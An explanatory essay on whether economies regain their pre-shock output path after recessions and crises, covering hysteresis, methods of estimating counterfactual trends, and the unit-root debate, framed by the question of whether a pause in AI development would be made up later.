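# Reversion to trend or permanent output loss after economic shocks, and what the evidence suggests about interruptions to AI progress

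## What would count as recovery from a shock?

An economic shock is a sudden disturbance, such as a war, a financial crisis, a pandemic or an ordinary recession, that knocks a country's output off its previous course. Output nearly always starts to grow again afterwards, but economists have argued for decades about whether it also returns to that course. On the older view, which Antonio Fatás summarised in *Will output return to the pre-crisis level?* (2009), a recession is a temporary dip below a trend, and the recovery brings output back up to it. Fatás added that this does not always happen after deep crises. Cerra and Saxena go much further in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018). They argue that after recessions of every kind, growth returns to its normal rate without a fast rebound, so the country stays on a lower path permanently.

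Disagreement about whether economies recover from shocks is partly about evidence and partly about the word "recovery", which can mean that output has regained its old level, its old growth rate, or the path it would have followed without the shock. Economists call that path the counterfactual path. They can't observe it, so they have to estimate it, and their estimates differ. Euro area output, for example, fell in 2009 and, according to *Scarring in Europe*, a note from the European money and finance forum SUERF, later regained its old level and growth rate but never its pre-crisis trend. People could therefore use the same figures to argue that the euro area had recovered or that it hadn't.

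AI forecasters ask the same question about a halt in development. If a treaty stopped work on the most capable systems for a year, would the field stay a year behind, or would it make up the time? The argument for catching up is that computing hardware may keep improving and accumulating while developers wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped, and so passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. Forecasters call this stored-up potential an overhang, and some fear it because a burst of progress may be more dangerous than a steady advance. Economic history provides a long record of interruptions and what followed them, but it is uncertain how well they compare to a halt in AI development.

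### A 10% loss, year by year

Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GDP per head divides that by the population. The difference matters most after wars and epidemics. If output and population both fall by a tenth, GDP per head does not change.

Suppose an economy has been growing 2% a year and its output stands at 100 when a shock immediately removes 10%. The table shows output after the shock at three growth rates. In the two faster cases, growth slows to 2% again once output reaches the counterfactual path.

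| Years after the loss | Counterfactual path | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% | Growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 102.0 | 91.8 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| 2 | 104.0 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 106.1 | 95.5 | 98.3 | 101.2 |
| 4 | 108.2 | 97.4 | 101.3 | 105.3 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 99.4 | 104.3 | 109.5 |
| 6 | 112.6 | 101.4 | 107.5 | 112.6 |
| 7 | 114.9 | 103.4 | 110.7 | 114.9 |
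| 8 | 117.2 | 105.4 | 114.0 | 117.2 |
| 9 | 119.5 | 107.6 | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 109.7 | 121.0 | 121.9 |
| 11 | 124.3 | 111.9 | 124.3 | 124.3 |

At 2% growth the economy is back at 100 after 5.3 years, and journalists might well report that the slump is over. By then the counterfactual path has reached 111, so the economy is still 10% below it. Only catch-up growth, meaning growth above the long-run rate, closes that gap, which is why the return to trend is slow. A year at 3% instead of 2% closes about one percentage point of the gap. At 3% the economy regains its old level in 3.6 years but needs 10.8 years to regain the path. At 4% it needs 2.7 and 5.4 years. If *g* is the old growth rate and *r* is the rate during the recovery, the time needed to regain the path after a 10% loss is ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*)) years.

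An economy growing at 2.2% a year would need 54 years by the same formula, and for most of that time its loss would look permanent. Careful researchers therefore distinguish persistent losses, which are still visible after many years, from permanent ones, which never close. No finite run of data can prove that a loss is permanent, although statisticians have tried to settle the question by testing for a unit root.

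An economy that returns fully to trend has still lost the output it failed to produce in the meantime, as the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, pointed out about the pandemic. In the example, the economy that recovers at 3% loses about seven months' worth of its original output before it reaches the trend path, and the one that recovers at 4% loses a little over three months' worth.

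### Four outcomes, as a gap and as a delay

*Europe 2020 Strategy* (De Koster, 2010), a set of European Commission slides, showed three possible paths for Europe after the financial crisis. On the first, output returns to its pre-crisis path and then rises above it. On the second, growth resumes from an "eroded basis". On the third, Europe loses both wealth and the potential for future growth. Splitting the first path in two gives four possible outcomes of a shock. In a return to trend, output regains the path it would have followed without the shock. In a level loss, growth returns to its old rate but output stays a fixed percentage below that path. In a growth loss, growth is lower afterwards, so the gap keeps widening. In the fourth outcome, output ends up on a higher path than before.

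We can measure the size of any of these as a gap or a delay. The gap is the percentage by which output falls short of the counterfactual path at a given date. The delay is the extra time the economy takes to reach a given level of output. The next table shows both measures for the same 10% loss. For the growth loss, assumed growth after the shock is 1%, and for the higher path it is 4% until output is 5% above the old course.

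| Outcome | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years | Delay in reaching 121.9 (due in year 10) | Delay in reaching 148.6 (due in year 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to trend, at 4% | none | none | none | none |
| Level loss | 10% | 10% | 5.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Growth loss | 18% | 26% | 20.5 years | 30.4 years |
| Higher path | 5% above | 5% above | 2.3 years early | 2.5 years early |

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal percentage changes, so steady growth appears as a straight line. A level loss appears as a lower line parallel to the original trend, while a growth loss appears as a flatter line that moves steadily further from it. The vertical distance between the lines corresponds to the gap, and the horizontal distance is the delay.

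How much delay a given gap represents therefore depends on the growth rate. A lasting 10% shortfall puts an economy that grows 2% a year 5.3 years behind its path, and one that grows 7% a year about a year and a half behind. For a quantity that doubles every year, the delay is less than two months. But a delay of a given length leaves a larger gap when growth is faster. A one-year delay leaves the 2% economy about 2% below its path, and the quantity that doubles every year 50% below.

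Journalists have sometimes measured losses in time rather than percentages. The Economist's *The Proust index* (2012) estimated how far the financial crisis had set back hard-hit countries: more than twelve years for Greece, ten for America and eight for Britain. The index combined seven indicators, so these are not delays in GDP. It counted the years since each country had last been at its current level. A measure of this kind shows no loss once a country has passed its old peak, even though the country may still be just as many years behind its counterfactual path.

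Economists have found examples of most of the four outcomes. In 2009, European Commission staff writing on VoxEU, a site for economic research, classified Mexico after 1994 and Sweden after 1991 as full recoveries, with Finland after 1991 a weaker case. They classified Korea after 1997 as a permanent level loss, and Japan after 1991 and Thailand after 1997 as widening losses. They thought a level loss of around 5% of GDP was plausible for the European Union. The eventual result in Europe is harder to classify. In SUERF's account, the euro area had a level loss but regained its growth rate. *Is recovery a myth?*, published in the Bank of Finland Bulletin in 2016, found both a downward shift in level and an apparently permanent decline in the growth rate after 2008.

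The higher path has more support in theory than in the historical record. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) surveys models in which a slump can lead to it by freeing idle resources for research or by driving uncompetitive firms out of business. Sweden and Finland come closest in practice. According to the VoxEU column, capacity grew faster in both countries after their crises, largely because of restructuring and innovation policy.

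A handful of famous crises is little use for estimating how often each outcome occurs. *Inflation and Activity* (Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, 2015) examined 122 recessions in 23 advanced economies, comparing output three to seven years after each one with an extension of the earlier trend. Output was on average at or above the old trend in 31% of cases and below it in the other 69%. In 33% of all cases the gap was still widening. These results count against the older view, but the test cannot distinguish a slow return to trend from a level loss. The imaginary economy that recovers at 3% is still 7% below its path in year three and 4% below in year seven, so it would be counted in the 69% even though it returns to its path by year eleven. Because any average shortfall counts, errors in the estimated trend would also put some recessions in that group by chance. The paper adjusted its trends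 downwards to guard against this, which makes the result more reliable but does not remove the problem.

### What an economy can lose

Potential output is the output an economy can sustain with normal use of its labour and capital. When spending collapses, actual output drops below potential, and economists call the difference the output gap. If only spending has fallen, the workers and machines are still there, so a full recovery is plausible. The loss can last only if potential output also falls.

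Economists can't observe potential output directly, so they often estimate it by smoothing actual output, and a long slump then lowers the estimate. Cerra and Saxena point to the United States after the financial crisis, where the gap between actual and potential output closed largely because forecasters lowered their estimates of potential output. A closed output gap is therefore not evidence that an economy has returned to its earlier path.

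Potential output depends on the workforce and its skills, the capital stock, and total factor productivity. The capital stock is everything durable that producers work with, such as buildings, machines, roads and software. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If labour and capital both grow by 1% and output grows by 3%, total factor productivity has risen by about 2%. Economists use it as a rough measure of technology and efficiency. It is rough because they calculate its growth as whatever output growth labour and capital don't explain.

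It matters a great deal which of these a shock damages. A country can rebuild machines and retrain workers, but Blanchard and colleagues note that output growth can fall permanently only if total factor productivity growth does too. That fits the Bank of Finland's diagnosis of the years after 2008 and the VoxEU column's reading of earlier crises, in which total factor productivity, not the labour market, explained why some countries did so much better than others. But the level of output can suffer a lasting loss even when productivity barely changes. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) finds that some falls in demand permanently lower employment and investment but have little effect on output per worker. The damage comes through long-term unemployment and people leaving the labour force, and the least productive workers are hit hardest.

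In the natural sciences, a system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on its history. In economics, hysteresis means that an economy's long-run level of output depends on the shocks it has been through. The everyday word is "scarring". Cerra and colleagues trace the term's use in the study of business cycles to the 1980s, when European unemployment rose and stayed high. The economist Laurence Ball later coined "super-hysteresis" for cases where a recession lowers the growth rate of output as well as its level.

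A lasting gap between output and its earlier trend does not establish hysteresis, because hysteresis means that the recession itself caused the gap. An oil-price rise or a banking collapse can cause a recession and separately hold output down for years. Expectations of weaker growth may also cause the recession, if they lead households and firms to cut their spending. To avoid these problems, Blanchard and his co-authors examined 28 recessions that followed sharp rises in interest rates and ended in lower inflation, which they took to be the result of deliberate policy. Such a policy reduces demand without directly harming productive capacity. Even so, 63% of these recessions left a sustained gap, compared with 70% of the rest, and they read this as a sign that hysteresis is real.

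Another of their results fits hysteresis less well. If recessions only did lasting damage, the later gap between output and its old trend should be no bigger than the original fall in output. Across 68 large recessions it was typically bigger, between one and two times the fall. Some of those economies had probably begun to slow before the recession started, so their output would have dropped below the old trend even without the shock. Attributing the whole gap to the shock would overstate its effect in those cases.

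## Which path would the economy have followed without the shock?

In the third quarter of 2014, six years after the financial crisis, American output was between 5% and 14% below the path it would otherwise have followed. Both figures come from the same GDP data. The only difference is the method used to estimate that path, and every such method has a bias.

### Extending the old trend

The simplest method is to assume that the old trend would have continued. The researcher takes the logarithm of output for some years before the shock, fits a straight line to it and extends the line. The measured loss depends heavily on which years the researcher includes.

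Martin, Munyan and Wilson (2014) studied this problem at the Federal Reserve in *Potential Output and Recessions*, and it is easy to demonstrate with the data published alongside their note. Inflation-adjusted US output peaked at an annual rate of $14.99 trillion in the last quarter of 2007 and stood at $16.15 trillion in the third quarter of 2014. Each of the first five rows below projects output past the peak at the average growth rate between a start date and the peak.

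| How the path is drawn | Growth a year | Path in late 2014 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from early 2000 to the peak | 2.5% | $17.7 trillion | 8.9% |
| Growth from late 2002 to the peak | 3.0% | $18.2 trillion | 11.5% |
| Growth from late 2004 to the peak | 2.4% | $17.6 trillion | 8.4% |
| Growth from late 2005 to the peak | 2.1% | $17.3 trillion | 6.6% |
| Growth from late 2006 to the peak | 1.8% | $16.9 trillion | 4.7% |
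| Growth from late 2001 to late 2005, continued from late 2005 | 3.1% | $18.8 trillion | 14.1% |

Moving the start date from 2002 to 2006 cuts the estimated loss by more than half and changes whether the economy appears to have been catching up. Output grew by 2.3% a year from its low point in mid-2009 to late 2014, so it was gaining on the two slowest paths in the table and falling further behind the rest. Using older growth rates would make the loss larger still. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023), which supplies Congress with economic projections, estimates that potential output grew 3.3% a year from 1991 to 2001 and 4.0% from 1950 to 1973. Extending those rates from the 2007 peak gives a shortfall of 13% or 17%.

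The best-known source of error is a boom before the crisis. If easy credit had pushed output above a sustainable level by 2007, a line through the boom years would start too high and probably rise too steeply, and part of the measured loss would be output that the economy could not have kept producing. Martin and colleagues guard against this by ignoring the two years before each peak. They take average growth over the four years before that and extend the line from there. The last row of the table applies their rule to the United States, where it raises the estimated loss instead of lowering it, because American growth was faster between 2001 and 2005 than in the two years that the rule leaves out. Booms may also be a smaller problem than people assume, since Cerra and Saxena find that growth booms do not typically precede crises and recessions.

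A gradual slowdown is harder to correct for. Martin and colleagues applied their rule to 117 recessions in 23 advanced economies between about 1970 and the financial crisis. On average, output was 5% below the old trend four years after the peak and 7% below after eight. Growth averaged 3.7% a year before these recessions and 3.1% in the four years after the low point, so there was no sign of catch-up growth. After severe recessions, the gap was 11% at four years and 12% at eight, which looks like a level loss. After mild ones, it widened from 5% to 8%. A short, shallow recession seems unlikely to do damage that is still growing eight years later. Growth was probably slowing in many of these countries anyway, as it did in the United States after 1973, and some presumably had another recession within the eight years.

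### Filters that follow the slump

Economists who don't want to impose a straight line often use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which lets the trend curve. If *y* is the logarithm of output and *τ* is the trend, the filter chooses the values of *τ* that minimise

Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises differences between the trend and the data, and the second penalises abrupt changes in the trend's growth rate. The researcher sets *λ*, the weight on smoothness, which is conventionally 1,600 for quarterly data. When *λ* is zero, the trend is identical to the data, and as *λ* increases, the trend approaches a straight line.

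The filter fits the whole series at once, so output after a crisis affects the estimated trend before it. Martin and colleagues ran it on successive editions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) data and forecasts for the United States. Where an edition's trend ended before 2013, they extended it at its final growth rate. The table compares actual output with each of these trends.

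| Edition of the data | Output in 2007 | Output in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.0% below trend | 14.6% below trend |
| 2006 | 1.1% below trend | 11.3% below trend |
| 2007 | 0.4% below trend | 8.0% below trend |
| 2009 | 1.1% above trend | 0.7% above trend |
| 2013 | 1.9% above trend | 0.5% below trend |

The 2013 edition implies that the economy had almost recovered and that 2007 had been a boom. Revisions to the GDP figures explain some of the change, but much of it arises because the slump lowers the filter's estimate of the trend. Cerra and Saxena object to revising the past in this way. They note that economists now estimate that output in 2007 was well above potential in most advanced countries, although there were no signs of overheating at the time.

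Hamilton (2018), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, argues that economists should abandon the filter because it produces cycles with no basis in the data and treats the end of a series very differently from the middle. He also finds that statistical estimates of *λ* are usually far below 1,600, which would make the trend follow a slump even more closely. He proposes instead to forecast output at each date from the four latest figures available at an earlier date, usually two years before, and to treat the forecast as the trend. Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, replies that this method also creates artificial cycles and requires an arbitrary choice about how far ahead to forecast. Hamilton's trend is no better suited to measuring lasting losses. About three years after a shock, every figure used in the forecast comes from the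 slump, so a permanent level loss no longer appears as a gap between output and trend.

### Forecasts from before, estimates from after

A forecast published before the shock cannot be influenced by what happened afterwards. Laurence Ball used the 2007 paths of potential output to estimate losses in 23 countries, and economists later compared output after the pandemic with forecasts made before it.

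For the United States, the obvious choice is CBO's 2007 projection. According to Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report*, CBO later cut its estimate of 2017 potential output by about 9%. By 2017 actual output had roughly reached the lowered estimate, so it was also about 9% below the 2007 projection. Extending the trend from 2000 or 2004 gives a similar shortfall.

However, forecasters can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the shock. CBO attributed about half of its 9% cut to a reassessment of trends that had begun before the recession. Older forecasts can make the loss look bigger. According to CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, CBO expected in 2005 that potential output would grow 58% between 2000 and 2015, but ten years later it put the figure at 38.5%. That lowers the estimated level in 2015 by 12%.

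Official estimates made after a shock have a different problem, because the shock itself can lower them. CBO estimates trends in labour, capital and total factor productivity from the previous and current business cycles, after trying to remove the effect of unusually high or low unemployment. Any weakness that this adjustment misses lowers the estimated trend. The OECD uses a similar method, and Martin and colleagues tracked its estimates through 62 recessions. Its median estimate of potential growth in the year of the low point was 2.3% when made a year earlier, 1.8% when made that year and 1.5% when made three years later.

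Such revisions would be reasonable if recessions had really damaged productive capacity. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, tested this by tracing how output and official estimates of potential output responded to different kinds of shock. Changes in interest-rate policy and government spending affected GDP only temporarily, yet estimates of potential gradually followed it. Changes in productivity had lasting effects on GDP, but the estimates took several years to reflect them fully. After oil-price shocks, GDP fell persistently while estimated potential rose. A Hodrick-Prescott filter that used only past data reproduced nearly all of this behaviour, which suggests that the elaborate official methods add little to a moving average. Valerie Ramey, the paper's discussant, called this part of it convincing (Ramey 2018).

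So we cannot infer recovery from a closed output gap, or a permanent loss from a lowered estimate of potential output, since a long but temporary slump would also have lowered the estimate.

Coibion and colleagues propose instead a method that counts only shocks with permanent effects as changes in potential output. On this measure, the gap between American output and its potential widened by about 5 percentage points between early 2007 and early 2017. Related methods gave 5 to 10 points. If these figures are right, much of the lost output was still recoverable a decade later. But the method assumes that changes in demand have no permanent effect on output. Cerra and colleagues reject it because hysteresis would make that assumption false. Coibion and colleagues can answer that most studies of monetary policy and government spending are consistent with temporary effects. Even so, their estimate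 cannot be used as evidence that demand shocks have no permanent effect, because the method already assumes this.

### Building a comparison from other countries

Synthetic control estimates the path from countries that the shock did not affect. The researcher finds the weighted average of those countries that best matches the affected country in the years before the shock. The output of that average after the shock, with the same weights, is the estimate of what the affected country would have produced without it. Suppose a country had closely followed a mix of 60% of one neighbour and 40% of another before the shock. If the neighbours then grow by 10% and 5%, the estimated path rises by 8%. If the country itself grows by only 3%, its output ends up 4.6% below that path.

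Unlike a straight-line trend, this approach can account for a slowdown that all the countries share. Researchers can also test it by applying it to each unaffected country as if that country had suffered the shock. If it finds equally large "losses" in those countries, the original result is weak evidence that the shock reduced output.

Estimating the path from comparison countries fails when the shock crosses borders. If those countries also suffer, the estimated path is too low and the loss looks too small. If they gain, perhaps by taking over the affected country's export markets, the loss looks too big. Canada would be a natural comparison for the United States, but its output also fell by about 4% between the third quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2009. After a worldwide crisis, there may be no unaffected countries to use. The method is much better suited to a local war or an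 earthquake.

### Was American growth already slowing?

None of these methods can show how much of the American shortfall the crisis caused. Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, argue that it caused almost none of the shortfall that remained in 2016. They estimate the path without the crisis by taking actual output per person and removing the movements that normally accompany changes in unemployment, a regularity known as Okun's law. The resulting path rises slowly after 2007 and then flattens. In their account, a deep recession hit an economy whose growth was already slowing sharply.

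They find that, after the adjustment for unemployment, business output per person grew 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly in the seven years after mid-2009 than in the three previous recoveries, a cumulative shortfall of 13.5%. Slow growth in total factor productivity accounts for 7 percentage points of the shortfall, and falling labour-force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) accounts for 6.1.

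The adjustment removes only the damage that shows up in unemployment. If the recession also slowed innovation or drove people out of the labour force for good, the adjusted path includes that damage and understates the harm the crisis did. Their argument therefore depends on showing that the causes of slower productivity growth and lower participation predate the recession. Their statistical tests date the slowdown in total factor productivity to early 2006 or before, which is too early for the recession to have caused it. Hall, Stock and Watson (2018), in *The Disappointing Recovery in U.S. Output after 2009*, think the most likely reason is that businesses had used up the easiest gains from information technology. Forecasters had also predicted a fall in participation before the crisis, as the baby-boom generation neared retirement. Demographic changes explain 1.2 percentage points of the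 1.8-point fall between 2010 and 2016.

CBO had reached a similar conclusion about the first three years of the recovery, attributing about two-thirds of the shortfall in growth to slower growth of potential output. This evidence is weaker than it appears because CBO's estimates of potential output readily follow actual output.

Cerra and colleagues accept that the American figures fit this explanation. They reply that one recession in one country cannot settle the question, and that a break in productivity growth does not explain the shortfalls in many other advanced economies. According to Federal Reserve data, output in mid-2014 was about 13% below its extended pre-crisis trend in Britain, 15% in the euro area, 10% in the United States and 4% in Canada. American retirements can't explain the British or euro-area shortfalls. The euro area's figure, however, includes the effects of a second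 recession that began in 2011.

But the comparison with Canada supports Fernald and colleagues. Canadian output initially fell about as far as American output, yet Canada's later gap was less than half as large, as one would expect if American growth had been slowing for separate reasons. The evidence that American growth slowed before the crisis makes it hard to blame the crisis for the whole American gap, but evidence from other countries makes it likely that the crisis did some further damage. CBO's half-and-half division of its revision is a reasonable, though imprecise, middle estimate.

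### How to check a claim of recovery

1. Find out when the benchmark was estimated. If a writer says that output has returned to potential, look up what the same institution expected before the shock.
2. Move the start date of the trend a few years in each direction. If the loss changes a lot, treat it as a range.
3. Compare a missed forecast with the forecaster's record in calmer periods. CBO had to raise its projections substantially during the 1990s, when productivity grew faster than expected, so large errors do not require a crisis.
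4. Look at how the gap develops. If it widens steadily after a mild recession, the assumed trend may simply have been too steep.
5. Check whether productivity or participation was weakening before the shock, and whether less affected countries slowed at the same time.
6. Be wary of forecasts that output will return to potential. The OECD's medium-term projections assume that output gaps close within four or five years, so the predicted recovery is an assumption of the forecast.

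## Do GDP statistics show that shocks are permanent?

Any estimate of the damage from a single recession depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. In the 1980s, economists tried to avoid this problem by studying the whole history of a country's output. If output always returns to a trend, a statistical test should be able to detect that gaps between the two shrink over time. Decades of such tests on American data have produced no agreement, mainly because a series that returns to its trend slowly looks almost the same as one that never returns.

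### Two models of output

In the first model, output moves around a fixed trend. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of output in year *t*, then

*y*ₜ = *a* + *gt* + *d*ₜ, where *d*ₜ = *ρd*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *g* is the trend growth rate, *d* is the deviation from the trend and *e* is each year's new shock. The factor *ρ* is at least 0 and less than 1, so a deviation shrinks every year to *ρ* times its previous size. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary.

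The second model is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *g* + *y*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Output still grows by *g* in an average year, but from wherever the last shock left it, with no trend line to return to. This model is the same as the first one with *ρ* set to 1, hence the name "unit root". The table shows how much of a 10% loss remains under different values of *ρ* if no further shocks occur.

| *ρ* | Loss after 10 years | Loss after 30 years | Time until half the loss has gone |
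|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.01% | 3 years |
| 0.95 | 6.1% | 2.2% | 14 years |
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 7.5% | 69 years |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | never |

A value of 0.8 would be easy to recognise, but at 0.95 more than half of the loss remains after ten years, and by then other shocks will have hit the economy. American business cycles last about six years on average (Nelson and Murray 1997, *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*), so economists have to detect a slow return to trend despite two or three later recessions and booms.

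The standard test, which David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed in the 1970s, estimates *ρ* and checks whether it is far enough below 1 to rule out a unit root. The estimate must be well below 1 because estimates of *ρ* tend to be too low. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, generated 10,000 artificial series of 160 observations with a true *ρ* of 0.95. The average estimate was 0.90, and 89% of the estimates were below the true value. The test also rejects a unit root only if the data provide strong evidence against one, so a failure to reject may just mean that the data are uninformative.

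### The case for permanent shocks

Until 1982 economists routinely modelled output as temporary movements around a fixed line. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser then tested 14 long American series, including gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income that is close to GDP. They could not reject a unit root in any of the series except unemployment, as Cerra and colleagues recount. Nelson and Plosser concluded that changes in technology and other "real" shocks mattered much more than economists had thought, and that monetary and fiscal policy mattered less, because they assumed that the effects of policy were temporary.

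In 1987 John Campbell and Greg Mankiw asked how much an unexpected 1% change in output should change a forecast of output in the distant future. The answer is zero if output always returns to trend, and 1% if it follows a random walk. They estimated 1.52%. The estimate is above 1% because weak growth in one quarter tends to continue into the next, so a fall deepens before it stops. But other economists, who modelled output as the sum of a permanent and a temporary part, put the figure at about 0.6%.

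Professional forecasters seem to agree with Campbell and Mankiw. Cerra and colleagues cite a study of 38 economies in which forecasters who raised their estimate of current output by 1% typically raised their ten-year forecast by about 2%. But this is only evidence of what forecasters believe, and their belief may come from the same literature.

### How much of a shock is permanent?

Campbell and Mankiw's method fits a model to the way growth in one quarter depends on growth in the last few, and then extrapolates it over decades. Cochrane (1988), in *How Big Is the Random Walk in GNP?*, argued that this can badly overstate persistence. A model chosen for its forecasts of the next quarter may miss a weak tendency for output to drift back over many years. He proposed to measure long-run behaviour directly, by comparing how much output varies over long and short periods. His variance ratio over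 *k* years is

variance of the *k*-year change in *y* ÷ (*k* × variance of the one-year change in *y*)

Suppose a coin toss each year makes output grow 2 percentage points faster or slower than usual, permanently changing its level. The variance of the one-year change is 2², or 4. Over ten years the tosses add up to a variance of 40, so the ratio is 40 ÷ (10 × 4) = 1. Now suppose each toss instead puts output 2% above or below a fixed trend for that year only. The change from one year to the next depends on two tosses, so its variance is 8. The ten-year change also depends on only two tosses, those for the first and last years, so its variance is also 8. The ratio is 8 ÷ (10 × 8) = 0.1, and it keeps falling as the period gets longer. The last row of the table combines the two kinds of shock.

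| Kind of shock | Variance of 1-year change | Variance of 10-year change | Ratio at 10 years | Ratio at 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent only | 4 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporary only | 8 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Both | 12 | 48 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The ratio in the last row approaches one-third over very long periods, because permanent shocks account for 4 of the 12 units of variance in the one-year change. Cochrane found roughly the same ratio for the United States, using data from before and after the Second World War. His evidence suggests that American output has a permanent component, but that most of the variation from year to year is temporary.

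Two later results make that figure less persuasive. Nelson and Murray calculated the ratio for 1946 to 1994 alone and got 1.15 at twenty years, which suggests that permanent shocks dominate. Their estimate is not very reliable either, since 49 years contain only two separate twenty-year periods. Cogley (1990), in *International Evidence on the Size of the Random Walk in Output*, applied the method to nine rich countries from 1871 to 1985 and found that only the United States had stable long-run growth. Most of the others had smoother business cycles but more variable long-run growth. Cogley's data include two world wars and the fast growth that followed the second, which would raise the ratio even if ordinary recessions did no lasting damage.

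A low ratio does not prove that any part of a shock is permanent. A series with a *ρ* of 0.9 always returns to its trend, yet its ratio at thirty years is 0.32, almost the same as Cochrane's estimate.

### Breaks in the trend

Pierre Perron suggested in 1989 that Nelson and Plosser had misread a few exceptional events. If a trend shifts once, a test that assumes an unbroken trend will wrongly indicate a unit root. When Perron allowed the level of American output to drop permanently in 1929, he rejected the unit root using the same data. For the years after the war, he allowed growth to slow in 1973 and again rejected the unit root. On this view, all shocks to the level of American output between 1909 and 1970 were temporary except the one in 1929.

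Perron had chosen the break dates knowing what happened, which made him more likely to reject a unit root. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews corrected for this by using a method that selects the date from the data. Nelson and Murray report that Perron's result then held for 1929 but not for 1973. They also tested the method on artificial series that had a unit root and no break. Searching these series for a break date produced a statistically significant break more than 90% of the time.

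*Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century* (Cheung, 1994) extended the approach to output per head in the G7 countries from 1900 to 1990. The standard test did not reject a unit root in any country, but tests that allowed for a break gave much less support for a unit root. Cheung concluded that the trend changed after the Depression in Canada, Britain and the United States, and after the Second World War in France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and that other movements of output around the trend were temporary.

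For large shocks, this result is closer to evidence against the older view that economies return to trend, though it is sometimes cited in support of that view. The method treats the Depression and the war as changes in the trend, and then finds that the remaining, smaller shocks fade. Because the test excludes catastrophes from the shocks it examines, it provides little evidence about what a catastrophe does to output.

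### Why the data cannot settle it

By the end of the 1980s some economists doubted that the question had an answer. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, asked whether economists know if output has a unit root and whether they should care. The paper's entire abstract reads "No, and maybe not." The two models, they point out, differ only in whether a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and no finite data set extends that far.

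Economists can still get an answer by assuming that short-run patterns reveal the long run, but the answer then depends on the assumption. Campbell and Mankiw had favoured a model in which growth depends on its last two values and the last two shocks. Christiano and Eichenbaum agreed that postwar American output plausibly has a unit root under that model. But if the model uses the last three values and the last three shocks, output appears to return to trend. Neither economic theory nor the data gives economists a good reason to prefer one version. Christiano and Eichenbaum concluded that we don't know how much of a shock lasts, even over just five years.

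Bayesian methods, which combine the data with explicit prior beliefs, had the same difficulty. According to Cerra and colleagues, Peter Phillips showed in 1991 that 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series were trend-stationary under one supposedly neutral prior, but 7 had a unit root under another.

Even a perfect test for a unit root would not show how much of a recession's damage will remain a generation later. A series with a unit root can be the sum of a random walk and a part that fades, and *A critique of the application of unit root tests* (Cochrane, 1991) showed that the random-walk part can be as small as one likes. Suppose that 1% of every shock is permanent and the rest disappears within a few years. Output then has a unit root, but a 10% loss shrinks to 0.1%. By contrast, if *ρ* is 0.99, output has no unit root, but three-quarters of the loss is still there after thirty years.

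Rudebusch showed that the tests can fail to distinguish between models with very different consequences, contrary to what some of their defenders argued. He fitted a trend-stationary model and a unit-root model to quarterly American GNP per head from 1948 to 1988, and both fitted well. In the trend-stationary model, the effect of a 1% shock grows to about 1.4% within six months, then falls to 0.7% after two years and 0.15% after five. In the unit-root model, it grows to about 1.6% and stays there.

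Rudebusch then generated 10,000 artificial histories from each model and ran the Dickey-Fuller test on each history. The statistic for the real data was −2.98, and lower values count against a unit root. The unit-root model produced a value at least that low in 15% of its histories, and the trend-stationary model produced a value at least that high in 22%. Economists could therefore reject neither model at the usual 5% level. After a correction for the tendency to underestimate *ρ*, the estimated return to trend was slower, with 37% of the shock remaining after five years, but the test still could not distinguish between the models.

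### Do longer data help?

If output returns to trend slowly, more years of data should make the return easier to see. *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP* (DeLong and Summers, 1988) used a century of American output per head and rejected a random walk. Francis Diebold and Abdelhak Senhadji reached a similar result in 1996 with data that began in the 1870s. Cerra and colleagues summarize this result as showing that *ρ* is probably just below 1, which means that shocks fade very slowly.

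Nelson and Murray objected to the older data. Official American GDP figures begin in 1929. For earlier years, economic historians estimated output in a few benchmark years, drew trends between them and used figures such as commodity production to fill in the deviations. A series built this way would probably appear to follow a trend even if actual output did not.

Their other objection is that the tests assume shocks are of a similar size throughout, whereas output was about four times as variable from 1930 to 1945 as it was after the war. Nelson and Murray generated series with a unit root and lowered output in 1930 only, by amounts ranging from about 10% to about a third. The tests then often rejected the unit root, even though every series had one, because a sudden fall followed by a full rebound makes the whole series look as if it returns to trend. The American slump of spring 2020 was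 also deep and short, so a test on data that include the pandemic could be wrong for the same reason.

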